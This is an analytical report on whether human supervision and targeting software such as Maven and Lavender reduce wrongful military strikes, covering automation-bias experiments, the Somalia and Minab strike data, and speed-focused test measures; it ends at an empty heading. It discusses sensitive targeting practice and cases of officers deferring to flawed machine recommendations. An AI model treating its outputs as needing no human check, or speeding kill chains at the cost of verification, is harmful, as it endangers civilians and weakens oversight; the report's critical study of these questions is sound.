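In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice had no value, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of damage from drone strikes so that they would take the task seriously.

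When the robot disagreed with them, 135 undergraduates changed their identifications 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In a second experiment, 423 online volunteers changed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them it was fallible. Its appearance made little difference: a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

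These participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. Deferring to a second opinion when unsure can be sensible, and the participants who changed their answers had initially been less confident. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people defer to machines more readily than to colleagues.

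Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge in 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. They switched most often for the human when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

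The estimated chance of switching answers on the AI's advice was highest, at 25%, among people with a middling amount of background in AI. It was 20% among those with the least and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough to be overconfident. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the switching rate is only an indirect measure of bias.

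Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the others 23%. Cadets were also more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. Those who disagreed with that claim outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed led by 27 points.

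The two research groups' results are easier to compare as the share of disagreements in which people gave way to the adviser. In the aircraft test, the advice was randomly wrong half the time, so the adviser should have contradicted people about half the time. If few people switched when the adviser agreed with them, people gave way in disagreements at about double the published rate.

| Participants | Accuracy without advice | Gave way when the adviser disagreed |
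|---|---|---|
| 135 undergraduates (Holbrook) | 72% | 58% |
| 423 online volunteers (Holbrook) | 65% | 67% |
| 702 young members of the public (Kahn) | 52%, in practice rounds | About 46% |
| 236 West Point cadets (Kahn) | 77%, in practice rounds | About 28% |

The tasks differed, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Guessing would score 50% on a choice between friendly and hostile, so the group that scored 52% could hardly do the task and had little reason to prefer its own answers. The cadets could do it, and that alone might explain why they switched less. Because the advice was right only half the time, anyone with some skill was better off ignoring it. With a computer that is right 99% of the time, ignoring the advice would cause errors.

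### Do students and volunteers stand in for crews?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public is a fair substitute for the military because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The cadet study weakens that argument, since the cadets differed in both skill and how often they deferred. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The public sample dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took the test, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed it.

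Cadets are not air-defence crews either. They took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and none had spent months at a console. A trained crew should be better at the task than any of these groups and so need less advice. But an experienced crew may have watched its system work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A short experiment cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months.

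Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Their percentages should not be used to estimate how often a Patriot or Aegis crew would accept a false track. The results do show that people can have the right answer, know that their adviser is fallible, and still defer to it within seconds. The 2003 shootdowns suggest that trained soldiers can do the same.

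### Giving the supervisor something to add

People who defend human supervision reply that these failures come from poor design and preparation, and that a well-equipped supervisor can add accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues, for example, suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. Baker's results are consistent with this, but in air defence the delay takes seconds from the veto window.

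Better displays could help a supervisor understand a track faster. A decision aid from the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme helped teams notice important contacts early, though the researchers did not measure mistaken shots. Displays can also overwhelm the people using them. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. CSET notes that the pilots then faced so many alerts that they did not recognise the plane had stalled, and it crashed in the Atlantic.

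Asking for confirmation more often does not solve the problem. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that halted so often with meaningless error messages that operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case an operator kept confirming and gave a patient repeated overdoses. Supervisors can become inattentive when alerts are too rare or too common. Someone on the Stark had silenced the missile warning because alerts were too common.

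The machine can also check the person. Airbus airliners have hard limits that stop a pilot from manoeuvring in ways that would break the aircraft or lose control of it. Boeing's limits warn the pilot, who can override them. CSET finds that both approaches have worked when the company applied them consistently. An air-defence computer could similarly block a shot at any track that gives a friendly reply, and it would need no veto window because it would act before the launch. The Gettysburg reportedly had such a safeguard, but it depended on an IFF check and did not stop either missile.

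Selective automation lets the machine fire by itself only on some kinds of target. Brookings reports that since 2003 the Army has required Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode. Crews may choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. The rule gives people time where they are most likely to need it, but it depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. In 2003 the computer classified both friendly jets as ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, so the new rule would have allowed automatic fire on them.

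People who have studied crews support training more than any other remedy, although there is little direct evidence that it reduces false engagements. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot simulations to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley recommends hard cases that teach operators when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army added such cases, but as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still left the operator's job before becoming fully proficient.

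Hawley does not want people to review every shot, because he thinks operators who distrust the automation and hold it back too tightly could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack. A commander may reasonably give up the veto then and accept some false engagements to avoid missed ones, but must decide beforehand what the weapon may fire at, because nobody will have time to correct it.

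## Do targeting-support systems reduce wrongful strikes?

A targeting-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. Most of these targets are on the ground, and many, such as buildings, never move, so the people approving them could have hours or days for checks that a Patriot crew had to make in seconds. How much they check depends on how their commanders use the time the software saves.

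### What Maven does and what people approve

The US military's main targeting-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests and Palantir took its place.

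Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what Maven does now:

1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. It proposes a unit, a weapon and a line of attack for each target.
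4. An officer selects a target and a way of striking it by clicking on a screen.
5. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

Maven does much of the finding, identifying and assessing in the kill chain, but people decide whether to fire. US officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. Because Maven does not strike targets itself, it would fall outside the definition in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which covers only systems that both select and strike their targets.

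Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, but according to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and others.

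According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. Brian Hudson writes in his opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 strikes. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

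These figures show how fast the campaign went, but not how much of its pace came from Maven. The number of aircraft and missiles within range also limits how many targets a force can strike in a day, and the United States had gathered many of both.

### More strikes at a lower error rate

The number of wrongful strikes depends on how many strikes are carried out and what share of them are wrongful. Targeting software can lower that share and still increase the number of wrongful strikes if it leads to enough additional strikes.

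| | Strikes | Share wrongful | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Software halves the error rate | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Software halves the error rate and triples the strikes | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Software cuts the error rate to a third and triples the strikes | 3,000 | 0.67% | 20 |

In the third row, each strike is half as likely to be wrongful, but the number of wrongful strikes rises by half. An advocate who says the software made strikes more accurate and a critic who says it killed more civilians would both be right. At Iran's pace of 340 strikes a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would still produce a wrongful strike about every three days.

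The table uses the same error rate for the extra strikes as for the rest, which is probably too optimistic. Planners tend to start with the targets they know best, so a longer list will include more sites with outdated or limited information. If the first 1,000 strikes had an error rate of 1% and the next 2,000 had a rate of 3%, there would be 70 wrongful strikes.

But extra strikes may also prevent harm. Destroying a missile launcher a day earlier may save the people its missiles would have killed, and a faster campaign may end a war sooner. US officials make this argument for Maven, saying its speed kept Iran from rebuilding its forces between strikes. Weighing the two effects would require knowing how many strikes were wrongful and what the additional ones achieved, and the Pentagon has published neither.

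### A vehicle near Barisha

Software that finds more objects can lead to more mistakes even when it works as designed, as one early strike shows. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the US surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle.

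The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, and that both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

By this account Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that was very little evidence of whether the people in it were hostile, which the commander had to judge in the middle of a raid. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the three men would probably have got home. If the vehicle had been carrying Islamic State fighters towards the compound, the same detection might have saved American soldiers. Detecting more objects reduces missed engagements but creates more chances for false ones. It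 reduces false engagements only if it also helps people tell who is in the vehicle.

### Somalia before and after

Maven reached the US base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017. Its developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

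| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, from 25 to 79, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes and about 19 from the higher rate per strike. To keep deaths at 25, US forces would have had to cut the rate to 0.16 per strike.

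The rise in the rate is less certain than the rise in the total. The rate was one strike in seven before Maven, or about nine strikes, and one in five afterwards, or about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed. A few very deadly strikes can also greatly change the average number of deaths.

Other changes at the time could explain both increases. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. In signal detection terms, the government lowered the firing threshold, which would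 be expected to produce more strikes and more errors per strike even without new software. The earlier two-year period also includes some months under the looser rules, which further blurs the comparison.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the figures are compatible with opposite conclusions. The 153 strikes killed 79 civilians in total. Suppose Maven contributed to 38 of the strikes. If those 38 killed an average of 0.25 civilians each, they were safer than the strikes before Maven, and the other 115 killed about 0.6 each. If they killed an average of one civilian each, they were much more dangerous than the earlier strikes, and the other 115 killed about 0.36 each, slightly fewer than before Maven.

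Shabibi concedes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from such records. He claims only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, and the Somali data support him. Palantir told him its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) points out that the article does not include a response from the Pentagon. The Pentagon could settle the matter by identifying which of the 153 strikes used Maven so that analysts could compare them with the rest.

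### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a UN panel, found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and reported that two cruise missiles hit the school. The strike was part of an attack on the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base.

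The UN mission's final count of the dead is 157, including 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the Minab prosecutor's count as 156, the same as Amnesty's. Earlier counts were higher. The UN mission's chair said in March that more than 168 people had died (UN News, 2026), and Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths.

#### An old record

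The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence divided the two between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Images from December 2025 appear to show people playing in the yard. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

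The US target record remained out of date. According to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, sent US Central Command data that labeled the building a military target. Officers there then used the outdated data to work out the strike coordinates.

Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that one analyst had flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The Decoder, summarising the report, describes the database, MIDB, as a product of the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

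This case resembles the recent air-defence shootdowns, in which someone on the defender's side usually had the missing information. Here, it had been stored in another American computer for about seven years.

#### A warning and a deadline

Yuan (2026), in *US struck Iranian girls' school because commanders ignored warnings*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays what three unnamed sources told CNN. They said the MIDB and MARS databases both carried warnings that officers had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. But in the last stage before the war, and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pressed for targets as fast as possible. Staff at Central Command focused on the most urgent ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not update many lower-priority records, some of them a decade old. Senior commanders disregarded the warnings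 for "expediency".

Two other safeguards may have been missing. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. According to Bloomberg, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, partly because of staff cuts.

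Those specialists belonged to a programme that the Pentagon launched in 2022 to plan around civilians before an attack, for example by mapping where they were in real time. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). By the end of August the Pentagon was considering bringing part of it back (Bowman and Fadel, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Nobody can test that claim, but the programme's task was to find out where civilians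 were, and nobody did that at Minab.

A rough estimate suggests that checking was feasible. If one analyst needs an hour to compare a building's record with a recent satellite image and a public map, 25 analysts can check 1,000 buildings in a 40-hour week. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. A thorough check might take ten times as long and occupy 250 people for that week, which would be hard to arrange in the last days before a war but not in the years before it.

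#### What part did AI play?

Within two weeks of the strike, US officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base would have been on a target list that the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

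The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, during the Kosovo war, gives this view some support. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three people.

Bloomberg's September investigation describes a larger role for Maven. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and in October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

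The two versions are fairly easy to reconcile, despite the argument over blame. The error was in a record that people had failed to correct, and no one has reported that Maven misread an image. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, which some officers took as a sign that somebody had already checked it. Officers might also have missed the school if they had compiled the list by hand, as planners missed the embassy in 1999.

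The evidence that haste contributed is more direct, but it comes only from CNN's sources, who said staff left old records unchecked because Pentagon leaders wanted targets quickly. In March, officials had told The New York Times that they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. The school was not an incoming weapon or a mobile target, and as far as anyone has shown, the attack on it could have waited a week. Maven had shortened the work of drawing up the target list, and Central Command could have used the time saved to recheck old records.

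AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, says the UN mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners may have had a reason to hurry, since a commander can leave. This seems to conflict with the account of a forgotten record, but they would both be true if officers had fresh intelligence about the commander and an old map of the base's buildings.

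#### The inquiries

The UN mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence, because US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Most press accounts call the offence an indiscriminate attack, but EconoTimes quotes the wording for a different offence, attacking a civilian object. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission asked US officials for information and a meeting but got no response.

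The US government has not published its own account of the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the damage "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. In April, Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation from an officer outside the command, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that by early July military leaders had still not ordered the DIA's usual full review of the intelligence. A Defense Department official said only that the investigation was continuing.

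Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. Bloomberg's sources said in mid-October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. When Petraeus spoke on 23 October, the Pentagon had not set a release date. Until it publishes the findings, the account of the stale record, the analyst's note and Maven's recommendation rests on unnamed people, though several news organisations have found sources who agree about the stale record.

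### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Israel's Lavender system reportedly listed people as targets, rather than buildings like the one targeted at Minab. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that officers knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong.

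If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could approve every name in 26 days. Checking that a target is male would catch an error only if the person on the list, or the person in view, was a woman. It would not catch a man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter, so the officers' approval could not have reduced the 10% error rate by much.

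The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If they did, a 20-second approval at the end would be less alarming, because an analyst would already have checked the target. Abraham's sources described the approval as close to a formality. No outside investigator has had access to the records that could show who is right. Human Rights Watch warned in 2024 that Israeli digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, which would be a problem under either account.

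The harm from the 10% error rate also depends on how the list is used. Commanders might tolerate that rate in a list of leads for analysts to investigate, where a wrong entry wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. In a list of people to kill, with almost no checking afterwards, nearly every wrong entry becomes a wrongful strike.

### Software that takes targets off the list

The best argument for targeting-support systems is that they could do the checking people skip. Albergotti's sources thought AI unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because a program can compare far more images and documents than a team of analysts can. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer than human drivers.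 But self-driving cars mostly replace trips that people would have made anyway, whereas targeting software may increase the number of strikes. Albergotti also warns that, at worst, automation could make deadly errors at scale.

Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking every target against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 sites that are now schools, clinics or homes. If the check flags 80% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the real military targets, it would flag 8 of the 10 civilian sites and about 50 others. Analysts would then have about 58 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000, so the computer's speed would improve accuracy by giving them more time for each doubtful case.

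A check of this kind also adds outside evidence, as a flight plan does for an air-defence crew. Rereading the outdated record on the school could not have done that.

Albergotti's sources said that US military reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send anything odd to computer-vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. It's unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. A reviewer with an outdated record and no older image beside the new one had little reason to ask. Running the comparison on every fixed target would mean that nobody had to become suspicious first.

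Such checks can fail because maps are incomplete or out of date in many of the places where armies fight, and an enemy that knew about the check could list a barracks as a clinic. The more serious weakness is that commanders can ignore the result. If CNN's sources are right, alerts in two databases already showed that the Iranian records needed updating, and commanders went ahead anyway. They might have ignored another alert too.

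The alternative is a hard limit, like those on an Airbus, that stops the software from passing a fixed target to a strike planner until someone has confirmed it with recent imagery. Some real targets would survive a few days longer, which is usually acceptable for a building. But a mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, and a delay could let it escape and kill people, so a commander would reasonably exempt such targets. That exemption should be narrow, because officers under pressure have a reason to describe any target as urgent.

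Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. More software will not help much if too few people are left to check what it flags.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and strike recommendations. Hudson wants a stricter rule that would require the military, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, to suspend the software in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. But in March 2026, while it was still investigating Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme with its own long-term funding.

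No published trial has tested whether automatic checks reduce civilian harm, so the 80% in the example is a guess. If it were right, the checks would cut wrongful strikes to a fifth, provided the number of strikes stayed the same. The gain would disappear if US forces struck five times as many targets. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose 2.4 times in two years.

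## Which test measures predict errors in the field, and which mislead?

The tests that armed forces make public seldom count mistaken attacks. Most measure how fast people and software work or how much work they complete, and some measure accuracy in conditions much easier than combat. A test measure helps to prevent mistaken attacks only if the units or weapons that score badly on it later make more of them, and nobody has shown this for most of the popular measures.

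### Faster times

Reaction time is easy to measure and worth knowing, because a crew that cannot fire before a missile arrives will fail to engage it. But it doesn't measure whether the crew identified the object correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado would probably have done well on a reaction-time test, since the Army had taught it to engage early. The officers at the southern battery who held fire on the second Hornet would have done worse, because they stopped to examine the flight data.

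Neither a model's speed nor kill-chain time, the time from finding a target to attacking it, shows whether the target was identified correctly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, developed computer vision for the Maven targeting system. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He also said that the best way to judge a year's progress was to measure "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast a model turns an image into a detection. The delay of the agency's models had improved by 80%, and in an exercise one unit had cut its kill-chain time from hours to minutes.

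A shorter kill chain can be harmless or dangerous, depending on which part became shorter. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those proportions, a ten-hour job contains 18 minutes of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to ten minutes and the analysts keep their 18, the job takes 28 minutes with no less checking. If the whole job takes five minutes, most of the checking has been cut. Total time alone does not distinguish the two cases, but a test could easily record how long people spend on identification.

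### More targets

Whitworth also said Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. A 20-person cell in the 18th Airborne Corps has already matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

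Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks people are gradually losing the ability to cross-check the results. If 100 analysts each worked a 12-hour shift, they could spend 72 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, enough for the one-hour check that might have identified the Minab school. At 5,000 a day, they could spend about 14 minutes on each.

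A unit can also process more targets per hour by not checking them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS's evidence for Maven's value shows gains in speed and output and includes no error rates.

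### Battle plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force improved on this by measuring quality as well as speed. In 2025 it ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared AI tools with military staff. After the first, it announced that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second, DASH-2, software developers had two weeks to build tools that match a weapon to a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI's plans were not workable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

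The Air Force's own account was more favorable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be right if the human plans were also often unworkable.

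Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person who spent 30 seconds checking each of the 6,000 would need 50 hours to find them. In practice, an officer would look at only a few solutions per problem, so the useful measure is how often the ones at the top of the list are wrong.

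The most impressive result came from the third experiment, DASH-3, in which the best AI tool was both faster and more accurate than people. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, including electronic warfare and protecting a drifting ship. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people, unlike the computer,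 forgot under pressure. The developers of the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and text so their program could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would be fairer. The experiment also hardly tested the kind of mistake Claude described, because the simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

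These experiments have an even bigger shortcoming as evidence about wrongful strikes. In DASH-2, someone had identified the target before planning began, so no tool could score badly for choosing the wrong one. A plan to hit a school can be viable if the planner believes the school is a barracks.

Speed has continued to dominate the announcements. After a follow-up in May 2026, Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quoted Ohlund describing "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" while his team was still analysing the data. Times are available as soon as an experiment ends, but somebody has to judge the plans one by one. In September, Edwards (2026) reported in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that researchers at the most recent event had also collected data on the operators' workload, which could help show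 whether software leaves people enough attention to notice a mistake.

### Maven's average

In 2024, Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow.

An average like 60% depends on the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose Maven scored 67.5% in clear conditions and 30% in snow. The same software would average 60% if one test picture in five showed snow, and 37.5% if four in five did. Maven's training data came largely from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes algorithms that struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. In 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

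Overall accuracy can also mislead when targets are rare. If one vehicle in a hundred is a missile launcher, a program that never labels anything a launcher is 99% accurate but finds no launchers. Engineers therefore measure recall, the share of real launchers that the program finds, and precision, the share of its "launcher" labels that are right. Low recall leads to missed engagements, and low precision leads to false ones. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, which means its precision was below 50%. For a Somali driver who could be mistaken for a target, that matters more than the share of objects Maven recognised.

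A program's score alone also doesn't show how well it works with people. If analysts miss 16% of objects and Maven misses 40%, and their misses are unrelated, the two together miss only about 6%. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But analysts and software each produce false alarms, so a test of the team has to count those as well as misses.

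The 2024 figures are probably out of date, since image recognition has improved greatly and CSIS reports that Maven has too. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones. In April 2026 the NGA's new director, Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that Maven's computer vision let analysts "rapidly triage" intelligence, but she gave no accuracy figure (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). The agency had accredited two AI models by May 2025 under a scheme meant to uphold positive identification. Publishing the scores a model needs for accreditation would be more informative than any speed figure.

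*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends breaking accuracy down by object type and comparing the data a developer used with data from the place where the system will operate. For Maven, this would mean separate figures for snow, desert and cities, and for how often it labels a civilian vehicle as military.

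### Tests that were too easy

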